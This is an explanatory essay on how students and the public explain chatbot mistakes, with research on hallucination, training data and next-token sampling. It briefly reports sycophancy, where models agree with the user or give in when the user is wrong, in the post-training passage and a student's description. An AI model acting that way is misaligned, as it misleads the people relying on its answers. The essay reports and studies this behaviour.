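# How non-experts explain language model errors: training data, statistical prediction and other accounts

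## How a chatbot produces text and what counts as an error

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek are built on these models. These chatbots get many questions right and some wrong, and the wrong answers often look just like the right ones. Chatbot users, most of whom have never studied machine learning, explain the wrong answers in several ways. Researchers in computing education and human–computer interaction have begun to collect these explanations.

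*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a typical mistake from a small test in May 2025. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist and the paper's first author. The prompt asked for the day and month only if the model knew them. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

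Pope and Tedre (2026), in *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, asked first-year computing students at a Finnish university why language models produce wrong or strange text, and sorted the answers into categories. Five of the categories fit the birthday case. Some students blamed the training data, which here would mean the text the model learned from lacked the date or had it wrong. Some blamed the way the model works, since it produces likely text and a likely date may not be the true one. Others thought the user had written a bad prompt, or that the chatbot had searched the web unsuccessfully. Some said the model had hallucinated, which may be an explanation or only a name for the mistake. The first four explanations place the error at different stages of producing an answer.

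### From training text to a finished answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) gives life scientists the rule of thumb that 1,000 English words come to roughly 1,300 tokens.

The first stage of training is pretraining, which Lin (2026) describes in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. The model receives a sequence of tokens from a very large body of text and returns a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. This lowers the average penalty, which at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability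 of 50% incurs a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 1% incurs about 4.6.

This procedure does not mark sentences as true or false. The model sees only examples of fluent language, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the text, so a large model learns them almost perfectly. A stranger's birthday doesn't follow from any pattern, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that pretraining makes a model prone to errors on such facts even when the training text has no errors.

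Pretraining is easy to watch on a small scale. Pope and Tedre's students used a browser tool that trains a miniature model, with two to four million weights, on a text they chose. The model produces random characters at first and recognisable prose within minutes.

A pretrained model continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Developers first train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, then reward the kinds of output that human raters judged better. Lin argues that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it produces a different model that behaves differently. People often imagine this stage instead as a filter added to a neutral core. Sharpton and colleagues trace one unwelcome behaviour, sycophancy (the tendency of models to agree with the user), to post-training.

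The weights stay fixed after training, so a conversation does not alter them. The input changes from one answer to the next. Developers call this input the context, and it consists of the product's standing instructions, the user's question (the prompt, in the everyday sense), the conversation so far, and any documents the product has fetched (a step called retrieval). The context has a maximum length, and material beyond it has no effect on the answer. Even material within the limit may have little effect, because models use long inputs unevenly.

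From this input the model computes a probability for each possible next token. Suppose that the answer so far reads "Kalai was born in", and that the model has picked up nothing useful about the date. The probabilities might look like this (the numbers are invented, and a real model would spread them over many thousands of tokens):

| Candidate next token | Probability | Probability at half the temperature |
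|---|---|---|
| March | 40% | 47% |
| June | 35% | 36% |
| October | 24.5% | 17.5% |
| teapot | 0.5% | under 0.01% |

The next step, sampling, chooses one token. The simplest rule takes the most probable token every time. More commonly, the software makes a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which favours the most probable tokens. Many systems also exclude the least probable tokens before drawing. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says in its technical report *A postmortem of three recent issues* that its software considers only the top tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, to avoid nonsense. With the invented numbers, March, June and October together reach a threshold of 0.99,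 so "teapot" is excluded. At 0.999 it would stay in, with a one in two hundred chance of being chosen.

The draw gives a month outside autumn about three times in four. Lowering the temperature does not help, because it makes October less likely. The take-the-top rule would print the same wrong answer, "March", every time. Reducing randomness makes the most likely token even more likely. This helps with a question such as the capital of France, where nearly all the probability is on one correct token.

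The software adds the chosen token to the input and runs the whole computation again to produce the next one. If the token was "June", the model now continues a sentence that contains "June", and a plausible day of the month follows. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before the answer, and they produce those tokens in the same way. The reasoning often improves the result because the final answer can build on it, though Sharpton and colleagues warn that fluent reasoning from a false premise still ends in a false conclusion.

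The user normally sees only the chosen tokens, so a date chosen with a probability of 35% looks the same on screen as one chosen with a probability of 99%.

### The model and the product around it

So far, this section has described a bare model. Most people use a model only as part of a product, in which other software writes the standing instructions, runs web searches, executes code, stores notes about the user and screens the output. Lin calls the bare model the "model" and the product the "system", and argues that many confused claims about language models come from mixing them up.

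DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights. Lin reports that in the company's app, filters on the server interrupt or overwrite answers on politically sensitive topics. Downloading the weights avoids those filters, but the model still refuses some requests because post-training put some of the censorship into the weights. A user of the app who sees an answer vanish can't tell whether the filters or the post-training caused it.

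The same distinction applies to knowledge. Information can reach an answer from the weights, which Lin describes as a lossy and biased compression of the training text, or from the input. Information stored outside the model, such as in user profiles or document collections, affects an answer only once the product copies it into the input. If a chatbot searches the web for Kalai's birthday and finds it, the date is in its input and need not be in its weights. On FreshQA, a set of factual questions that Lin cites, adding retrieved text to the prompt improved the accuracy of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, by between 32.6% and 49.0%, with no change to the model.

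Retrieval adds new sources of error, because the search can return the wrong page and the model can misread the right one. Sharpton and colleagues write that tools move the problem of checking elsewhere but don't remove it. They also note that the assistants most researchers use now commonly have such tools switched on by default. "The search failed" can therefore explain a wrong answer only if the product ran a search, which can vary between answers from the same underlying model.

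### Kinds of error

The birthday answers are fluent, plausible and false. Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, year and university, and none had the right title or year. Most people mean this kind of answer when they say "hallucination". The word's history is disputed, but in technical use it usually means output that is false or unsupported. OpenAI counts declining to answer separately from both accurate answers and errors, and "I don't know" would have been a good reply to the birthday question.

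An unfaithful summary is a different kind of error. A model asked to summarise a paper may attribute to it findings that the paper never reported, as Sharpton and colleagues warn. The correct material is in the input, so a gap in the training data is a poor first guess at the cause. To mark this difference, some researchers call an output an intrinsic hallucination when it contradicts the prompt and an extrinsic one when it contradicts the training data or the outside world.

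Models also fail to follow instructions, for example by overrunning a word limit or answering in the wrong format. The birthday case is another example, because the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. One wrong output can therefore be two kinds of error, and each may need its own explanation. In the birthday case, one would explain why the model had no reliable date, and the other why it gave a date anyway.

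Language models also make reasoning errors. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) discuss a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there to be washed. Answering correctly requires no obscure knowledge. Hu and colleagues attribute the error to a strong association in the training text between short distances and walking, which outweighs the need to bring the car. They had OpenAI's GPT write everyday questions with similar traps from a set of templates, filtered and varied the results to produce 500 questions, and tested four models on them with web search and other tools switched off. The error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. In a companion test, the models had to tell apart pairs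 of similar scientists, and many errors remained even where a model gave the relevant facts correctly when asked for them one at a time. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can have the information and still produce the wrong answer.

Chatbots also miscount letters. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three, when the correct answer is one. In their later paper, they attribute counting errors to a poor representation of the problem inside the model. Tokens are probably part of the cause, since the model reads chunks of words rather than letters. Both research groups count these errors as hallucinations, so some technical papers use the word much more broadly than people ordinarily do.

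Nonsense output differs from other errors because the text isn't even plausible. In late August 2025, some people who had written to Claude in English got replies with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic traced this to a misconfiguration on some of its servers, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in that context. A separate bug in the same weeks affected the step that selects the most probable tokens and sometimes dropped the top one. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Bad training data didn't cause these errors, and neither did the general tendency to produce likely text, because the output was unlikely. The miniature models in Pope and Tedre's classroom also produce nonsense, but because they have barely begun to train.

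All this makes it hard to mark a general explanation right or wrong. The explanation that a model had too little training is right for random characters from a tiny model, partly right for the birthday error, and probably wrong for the car wash error. Pope and Tedre asked their students how and why models produce text that is "incorrect, implausible, or nonsensical", without separating the three, so the students may well have had different errors in mind when they answered.

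### Folk theories

Researchers call these informal explanations folk theories. Lin defines them as intuitive, informal explanatory models, often partial and tacit, that people use to make sense of a technology and to guide how they use it. Researchers study them mainly because they guide behaviour. Someone who blames the prompt will rewrite the question. Someone who blames old training data may switch on web search, and someone who thinks the model produces likely text regardless of truth has a reason to check the answer elsewhere. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026), a focus-group study, found that people build their theories of chatbots from terms such as "machine learning", their own experience and analogies with familiar objects, and that these theories shape how they go on to use chatbots. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, reports that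 users' explanations also influence whether they hold the model, its designers or themselves responsible.

"Folk" describes a way of explaining, so experts can have folk theories too. Rip (2006), in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists*, found that scientists and policy makers relied on a general rule about public reactions to new technology. They had drawn the rule from the impasse over genetically modified food and used it to decide how to avoid a similar impasse over nanotechnology. Expertise does not remove intuitions either. Research reviewed in *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments* found that biologists under time pressure fall back on the intuitive view that plants are not alive.

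Some of the best-known folk theories about language models began as expert arguments. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique of the models' scale, the sources of their data and the harms of human-like synthetic text. Lin argues that it became a folk theory when people detached it from that critique and used it as a complete description of the models. Lin finds a similar shift in academic publishers' rules for authors. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science both warn that a model may give an incomplete picture because its training data stop at a certain date. The warning is true of a model on its own, but it overlooks products that search the web, even though the people who wrote it are not laypeople.

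## What people say when asked why a chatbot went wrong

Researchers have studied how non-experts explain chatbot errors using classroom studies, online surveys, focus groups and a national poll, and no two teams asked quite the same question. Some asked why language models make mistakes. Others asked how a chatbot arrives at any answer, so their results don't show how those people would explain an error. Pope and Tedre asked the same students directly about errors before and after a lesson.

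### Before and after training a tiny model

The students were taking a compulsory introduction to computing that had not yet covered machine learning or language models. Within one week they answered two short open questions about how and why language models go wrong, did a homework task, and answered the same questions again. The first questionnaire and the task had 198 participants, and the second questionnaire had 222. The analysis covers the 162 students who completed everything and agreed to take part in the research.

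For the homework, they trained miniature models in the browser tool, the Little Language Machine, which runs on the student's own laptop. These models are transformers, the type of neural network behind the large chatbots, but one typical version processes at most 128 tokens at a time. A student chooses a training text (ready-made options include children's stories and the works of Shakespeare) and a model size, then starts the training. The page shows the model's average penalty for wrong predictions during training, and the student can ask the model for text at any stage. The page also shows whether the text is large enough for the chosen model. The students then wrote short reflections on how and why the model's behaviour had changed.

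Pope and Tedre sorted the answers into categories they developed while reading them. They mention eight categories but list seven. Five are the explanations that fit the birthday error, from the training data to hallucination. Another is that the system lacks human intelligence. The last covers some students who thought the model gets its results in English and then mistranslates them into Finnish.

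| Explanation | Mentions before the task | Mentions after the task |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20 | 62 |
| Failed web search or bad translation | 37 | 10 |

The share of students who gave training-data explanations rose from 13% before the task to 38% after it. This broad category includes too little data, poor data, biased data and too little training time. After the task, students often wrote that the model had seen too little text or had not trained for long enough. Others still blamed the prompt, randomness in the model or hallucination, though often in more accurate terms than before.

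The answers people gave before the task are a better guide to what they believe without being taught. Even computing students mentioned a failed search or a bad translation nearly twice as often as the training data. Pope and Tedre count both as misconceptions. But many chatbots do search the web, so students who blamed the search may have been right about some of the errors they had seen.

### What the classroom result can support

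The rise from 20 to 62 is too large to be chance, although Pope and Tedre used the wrong test. They ran a two-proportion z-test (z = 5.09), which compares two separate groups, but here the same students answered twice. McNemar's test, the usual choice for paired answers, uses only the students who changed their answer. If b students began to blame the data and c students stopped, its statistic is (b − c)/√(b + c).

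Assuming that each mention came from a different student, the totals imply that 42 more students began blaming the data than stopped, so b − c is 42. If nobody stopped, b + c is also 42 and the statistic is about 6.5. If all 20 of the original students stopped and 62 others began, b + c is 82 and the statistic is about 4.6. The result is therefore significant even in the worst case, since the conventional threshold is 1.96.

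The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. By the second questionnaire the students had had time to discuss the question, look it up or think about it for longer. Answers about language models can also shift without any teaching. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which scores on questions about language models fell in every group, including one that received no tutorial. Still, one explanation became three times as common straight after a task about it, so the task probably had some effect.

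It is harder to know what the students had learned. They had just watched a small model produce gibberish because it had barely trained, on a page that showed whether the text was large enough. They were then asked again, as part of their course, why language models produce nonsense. "Too little data" correctly describes what they had seen, but they might explain differently why ChatGPT invents a reference. What is true of a model with four million weights also may not be true of one many thousands of times larger. The questions were about "language models" in general, so a student could answer correctly while thinking only of the small model.

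Pope and Tedre conclude that students moved towards explanations based on data and on the model, but they tested for an increase only in the data-based explanations. They also did not measure trust or behaviour, so the study can't show whether students who blamed the data went on to check chatbot answers more carefully.

After a week spent training models and a homework task on training, about 100 of the 162 students still did not mention the training data. This is not necessarily a failure, since saying that the model predicts likely words is also a good answer.

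### Final-year students and the word "hallucinate"

More advanced students gave a different mix of answers. In autumn 2025, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026, *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*) surveyed 63 final-year computer engineering students at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi. Through the course website, they asked for examples of hallucination and ways of spotting it, and then asked, "Do you know why LLMs hallucinate? Discuss!" Fifty-two students answered that last question, though nine of them said they were unsure. Five others wrote that they didn't know, and six skipped the question.

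Most of the students blamed the way the model generates text. Over 40% of the comments in this group described the model as predicting the next word from statistical patterns. In other comments, students pointed out that it cannot check what it produces, or that it always has to produce something. One student had never seen ChatGPT admit to having no answer, and concluded that it answers "just for the sake of giving me an answer".

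Only twenty comments blamed the training data. Ten of these mentioned gaps in the data, two mentioned bias, and the rest mentioned errors. A few students blamed vague prompts or very long conversations. Some comments showed plain misunderstandings, such as the idea that hallucination happens "when tokens get very large".

The statistical account came first in Abu Dhabi, while the training data account gained most in Finland. Three more years of study may explain part of the difference, and the wording of the question probably explains part of it too. "Hallucinate" is a technical term with a standard explanation, and anyone who looks it up will soon read about next-word prediction. The Abu Dhabi students answered online, under their own names, for a course. One began with "upon doing some research, I found that", and Shoufan and Esmaeil accept that others may have looked up an answer or asked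 an AI for one. Some answers may therefore repeat what the students had just read, though a student who repeats an explanation may well come to believe it.

The students also used the word for more than invented facts. In their descriptions of their own examples, nearly a quarter of the comments on what had gone wrong were about wrong or non-existent sources. Another 14% were about answers that were incomplete, irrelevant or too general, and some described a chatbot repeating itself or giving in when the user was wrong. An explanation of why a chatbot makes up a reference may not explain why it gives a vague answer.

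More surprisingly, the idea of a database persisted among students about to graduate in computer engineering. One wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data that they learned". Shoufan and Esmaeil call this the search-engine model, in which a chatbot looks for a stored answer and makes something up when it can't find one. They suggest that this belief may be why so many students blame gaps in the data.

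If they are right, "it wasn't in the training data" can express two different beliefs. One person means that the model saw too few examples to learn a pattern, while another means that it looked for a record and found none. A researcher who counts mentions of training data, as in a study like Pope and Tedre's, will put both in the same category. But the second person will expect the model to get right anything it has stored, and will expect a complete database to end errors. The car wash error, where models had all the facts they needed, should therefore surprise the second person but not the first.

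### Looking up the answer

The database idea is widespread outside universities. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, weighted the sample to represent the country, and published the full dataset. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a post on education researcher Punya Mishra's website, analyses the answers. One of the poll's questions was what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt.

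| What the AI is doing | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human writes in the background | 6% |

The margin of error is 3.2 percentage points, so the database's lead over next-word prediction is real. The 6% for a hidden human is less convincing. In the same poll, 5% said chatbots mainly play video games and another 5% said they control robots. Apparently a few per cent of respondents will pick almost any answer, through carelessness or for fun, and they may account for most of the 6%.

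Experience with chatbots made almost no difference. Among regular users, 44% chose the database and 27% chose next-word prediction. The margin of error is wider for part of a sample, so the poll could have missed a small advantage among users, but not a large one. This makes sense, because a correct answer looks the same on the screen however the chatbot produced it. Users and college graduates did do better on a question about how AI systems learn to write. Overall, 39% said the systems read huge amounts of text, 33% said programmers write rules for them, and 23% said people type in answers to millions of questions.

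Some people therefore believe in both training and lookup. Since 39% said that AI learns by reading and only 28% said that it guesses words, at least 11% of respondents chose reading to explain how it learns but a database, a script or a human to explain how it answers. Presumably many of them think that the model stores the text it reads and finds it again later. Shoufan and Esmaeil suspected that this belief lay behind their students' talk of gaps.

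The pollsters asked what it means for an AI system to hallucinate, but they did not ask why chatbots make mistakes. About half of respondents (51%) knew that hallucinating means making things up. Another 21% thought it means that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% that too many questions have overwhelmed it.

*How do people think AI works?* warns that people who imagine a database are likely to trust chatbots too much, because they assume that the answers are verified facts. That is plausible, but the percentages don't establish it. At least 23% of respondents (51% minus 28%) knew what hallucination means but did not choose next-word prediction. These people had some idea that AI can invent things, even though most of them probably pictured it looking up answers or following a script. People who imagine a database may also still expect some of its entries to be wrong. Testing the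 warning would require checking whether the people who chose the database also trust chatbots more.

The survey also didn't offer "it searches the web" as an answer, though this was true of many chatbot answers in August 2025. Anyone who had watched ChatGPT search and cite pages may have chosen the database as the closest option. The four shares add up to 100%, which leaves no room for people who didn't know. In Abu Dhabi, by contrast, 11 of 63 final-year engineering students gave no explanation, and nine more were unsure of theirs. The share of Americans who firmly believe that chatbots use a database is therefore probably well below 45%.

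*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found the same idea without giving participants fixed answers to choose from. Many of the women, who had all asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, were unsure how the chatbots produced responses. They often assumed that the system rephrased online sources or searched databases. Some people therefore hold the lookup theory even when no pollster offers it as an option, although the polls may have made it look more firmly held than it is.

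### Different mistakes, different explanations

People also explain some mistakes differently from others, which researchers can't detect by asking about "errors" in general. The evidence comes from *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), a study of apologies. Its participants were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the main analysis covers 162 of them.

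Each participant read three short conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, Alice says she likes problem solving and teamwork, and the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching. She asks whether it would have suggested the same to a boy. In another, the chatbot cites an article on mindfulness that does not exist. In the third, it gets a reservation time wrong because of a time zone. Participants rated how angry each mistake would make them, whether they would stop using the chatbot and whether they would trust its next answer. Then they explained their ratings in their own words.

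The table gives the share of these comments that named a cause and the share that simply accepted that AI makes mistakes. A dash means the researchers list no such comments for that conversation.

| Comment | Wrong time | Gender bias | Invented article |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's input or behaviour caused it | 11.8% | 10.3% | 4.1% |
| The AI lacked necessary or current information | 10.8% | – | – |
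| The training data are flawed | – | 9.2% | – |
| The programmers coded it badly | – | 11.8% | – |
| AI can make mistakes | – | – | 20.1% |

People cited the training data only for gender bias. When the chatbot gave the wrong time, they thought the cause was missing information or something the user had done. When it invented an article, they offered hardly any cause. A fifth accepted that AI has limits, and many others went straight to whether they would trust it again or use it differently. Of the three errors, this one best fits the statistical account, yet the list of responses has no category for predicting likely words.

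These numbers are small. The percentages fit a base of about 195 people, which is everyone the researchers recruited, including a pilot group and people they later excluded. On that base, 9.2% is 18 people. Some of the 18 may have repeated what they had just read, because in one apology in the gender conversation the chatbot blamed stereotypes and biases in its training set. In the explanatory apology for the invented article, the chatbot also referred to its training, saying that it relies on patterns from that training without checking them in real time, but hardly anyone seems to have picked that up. The idea that biased data produces biased advice is easy to grasp and remember, and it was probably familiar to many participants before the study.

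Nobody had asked these participants for a cause, so their comments, unlike the classroom answers, show how often people bring one up unprompted. Even for gender bias, where causes came up most, the three causes in the table add up to only 31%. Most people judged how serious the mistake was (40% called the gender bias minor) or decided what to do next. Someone who gives a neat explanation when a researcher asks for one may never think about causes while using a chatbot.

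The study's main purpose was to compare three apologies: a bare "I'm sorry", one that explained the mistake and one that showed sympathy. Participants saw them in pairs and chose between them. Overall they preferred the explanation, and about half of those who chose it said they liked being told why the error had happened. For the invented article, however, no apology was clearly preferred after Ashktorab and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. For the gender bias, participants preferred sympathy. Some of them thought that blaming the training set was a way to avoid responsibility, which suggests that people can accept a causal explanation and still object to hearing it from the chatbot.

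People may explain incoherent text in yet another way. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites research by Rapp and colleagues in which experienced users saw nonsensical replies as errors, while novices thought the model had produced them of its own accord.

### How the question shapes the answer

Fixed answers make it easy to count beliefs, but they also decide which beliefs exist. Lincroft and colleagues wrote one of the most careful multiple-choice questions on this subject, as part of a test for 61 people with no background in AI. In the question, a chatbot that can't search the web confidently states something false, such as citing a court case that doesn't exist. Participants had to choose the best explanation from these four:

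- The model retrieved the wrong entry from a stored database of facts.
- It predicted likely text, in the same way as it produces true statements.
- It learned the false fact from its training data and repeated it.
- It suffered a temporary glitch.

The second answer is correct. The question avoids several of the problems in the poll and the classroom study, because it specifies one kind of error and rules out a failed search. However, the only answer about data is that the model repeated a falsehood. Neither the Finnish students who blamed too little data nor the engineers in Abu Dhabi who blamed gaps would find an answer that matched their explanation. One of those engineers wrote that when models lack data on a topic, "they try to fill in the gaps by guessing". This explanation involves both data and prediction. Respondents can give both parts when answering an open question, but a multiple-choice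 question has to separate them.

The test also can't measure what participants believed beforehand, because they took it only after a session with one of two interactive tools that show how language models work. They were interested volunteers who had just spent up to an hour on the subject. Even so, the two groups answered 57% and 67% of the thirteen questions correctly, while random guessing would give 25%. The groups were less than five percentage points apart on the question about the false statement.

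The results of open questions depend heavily on who sorts the answers. Shoufan and Esmaeil report that they agreed on about 93% of the codes for the causes of hallucination, but one of them assigned the codes and the other marked each as right or wrong, which makes agreement easier than if both had coded alone. When two members of Lincroft and colleagues' team independently coded short written comments about the tools, their agreement was only 0.47, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They settled the differences by discussion. Pope and Tedre report no agreement figure. A shift from 20 to 62 is too big for a few doubtful cases to matter, but "not enough data" and "the model only knows patterns from its data" are similar explanations, and another reader might separate them differently.

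Focus groups can show how people reach an explanation. Participants in the discussions that Li and colleagues analysed offered theories in three areas: where a chatbot gets its knowledge and how it works, what it is like, and what users expect of it. An explanation of errors can draw on all three. Someone who compares a chatbot to a search engine already has a theory of where its knowledge comes from, expects its answers to be correct, and has a reason to suspect a bad source when they aren't. A questionnaire with one question about causes would record only the suspicion of a bad source. But people in a focus group hear each other's theories and may adopt them on the spot, so the discussions don't reliably show how common a theory is.

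Most of these studies also have unrepresentative samples. Two samples consist of computing students, and most of the paid volunteers already knew chatbots. In Lincroft and colleagues' study, 52 of the 61 participants used generative AI at least several times a week. The Searchlight poll is the only one of these studies with a sample weighted to represent a whole country, the United States, and 42% of the adults in it had never used a chatbot. Its answer options did not include translation, an explanation common enough in Finland that Pope and Tedre gave it its own category. People who use chatbots in Thai or Swahili may have other explanations that an American questionnaire would never turn up.

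## The view that errors come from the training data

The simplest data-centred account is that a language model learns from text, so it can only be as good as the text it read. This view appeals to both experts and non-experts. One American quoted in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) called AI "notoriously inaccurate" because it gets information from Reddit and similar places, where "anyone can say anything". The philosopher Šekrst writes in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) that "one primary cause of hallucinations lies in the data itself".

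The best argument for this view is that a model scores better in pretraining when it gives a high probability to whatever the text contains, true or not. If the text repeats a popular falsehood, a model that predicts it scores better than one that predicts the truth, and more training on the same text makes the model more likely to repeat the falsehood.

"Bad data" can mean at least four things. The training text may contain false statements, be lopsided, be out of date, or say too little about the subject. Two surveys of the technical literature, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), together cover all four. Each problem causes errors in its own way, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

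### False statements in the text

If many web pages say that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a language model trained on them is likely to repeat the claim when asked about smashing mirrors. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call such answers imitative falsehoods. They wrote 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model they tested, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

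The effect of model size is better evidence for this view than the 58%. Larger models fit their training text more closely, so they should repeat more falsehoods if the text is the source, and they did. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth of its size. The smallest GPT-3 answered the mirror question by describing a mirror as a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The larger models did better on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception, so the wording probably doesn't explain their lower truthfulness.

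The 58% figure is a poor guide to how often models went wrong in ordinary use, because Lin and colleagues threw out draft questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly and drew on that experience when writing the rest.

Newer models repeat far fewer myths. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, gave four models 50 false statements, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 accepted 8% of them, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o 24%. The comparison figures for people were 51% and 63%. Yet the myths were very probably in the models' training text, and most of the models could write persuasive passages in favour of them on request. A falsehood in the training text therefore doesn't determine what the model will answer. Koopman and Zuccon can't say why the models did so well. The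 training text may refute these myths more often than it repeats them, but the companies don't publish that text.

Some falsehoods should also be easier to overcome than others. Suppose half of all pages about a person give the right birthday and the other half give a wrong one. If the wrong pages are split evenly among five dates, each of those dates appears on only 10% of pages, far fewer than the right one. But if the wrong pages all copied the same mistake, that date appears as often as the right one.

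Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models prefer the truth once this head start is gone. He trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P(wrong) over every possible wrong solution).

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its text would score 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million weights scored 59%, a modest preference for correct solutions. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, it scored 49%, which is no preference. Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions even with random errors. In a further experiment, the correct solution beat a different consistent rule, so making errors consistent doesn't always remove the preference for correct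 solutions. Still, popular myths are closer to the consistent rule than to random slips, which may be why misconceptions survive training more easily than typos. It is not yet known whether this holds for models thousands of times larger, trained on ordinary prose.

### Lopsided and outdated text

Training text can mislead a model even if every sentence in it is true. Hu and colleagues, who studied the car wash question, give the example of asking a model whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". Text about special relativity mentions Einstein so often that the model may choose him despite the word "not".

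In their mathematical treatment, the odds of the wrong answer against the right one are at least roughly

(frequency of the misleading association) / (frequency of the correct association).

If the misleading association is 20 times as common in the training text, the model favours the wrong answer by about 20 to 1. The formula assumes that the rest of the question doesn't shift these odds. This is a strong assumption, because a model that uses the whole question properly would avoid the error, and many do. On 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning settings. Hu and colleagues did not count associations in the models' actual training text, so their results fit the explanation but don't confirm it.

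Social bias can arise in the same way. If most sentences about nurses refer to women, a chatbot may suggest nursing to a girl and engineering to a boy, even though all those sentences are true.

Outdated text causes errors because a model's weights stay fixed after training while the world changes. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) asked models to write Python programs and looked for packages (ready-made pieces of code) that were missing from the public index. They found up to 72% of the missing names for one model in large collections of web text, although the names had looked invented. Some belonged to packages that their developers had since retired, so the model was repeating information that was once correct. Others were private names from a single project, or names of parts of other packages.

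The 72% is 21 of 29 names, and the researchers had to guess which text that model was trained on. For OLMo, the only one of these models with published training data, they found 28 of 73 names, or 38%. They don't report how many of the names were out of date.

### Too little text

Each time a fact appears in the training text, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly, making the model more likely to state that fact. These adjustments add up when a fact appears thousands of times, but the model may not retain a fact that appears only twice among millions of others.

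In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how language models' accuracy on a question varies with the number of relevant training documents. For the question of where Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

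People who had the relevant page in front of them did best on questions about obscure facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. To test cause directly, Kandpal and colleagues also deleted every relevant document for a set of questions, trained a smaller model from scratch on the remaining text, and compared it with a model trained on the full text. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Few claims about why language models err rest on such an experiment, because training a model twice is expensive.

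*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the open model Pythia-12B rises with how often a person or thing appears in the training text, and also with how often the exact name used in the question appears there. Kalai and colleagues mathematically derive a minimum error rate for facts that appear only once.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, extended this work to recent models. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used an automated service, which Smith co-founded, to check about 8,900 of them. Each reference got a score between 0 and 1 for accuracy and relevance. For the 16 models best suited to the comparison, the scores roughly follow

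score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. S stands in for the amount of training text, which most companies keep secret.

Ten times as many works on a topic adds 0.46 inside the brackets, which raises the score by about 0.11 at most. A model ten times as large adds 1.48, which raises the score by up to about 0.35. The text is therefore only part of the explanation, even in the case that best supports the data-centred account. The same text produces different results in a small model and a large one because the small model has less room to keep facts apart. The number of works on a topic and the size of the model together account for about 60% of the variation in scores.

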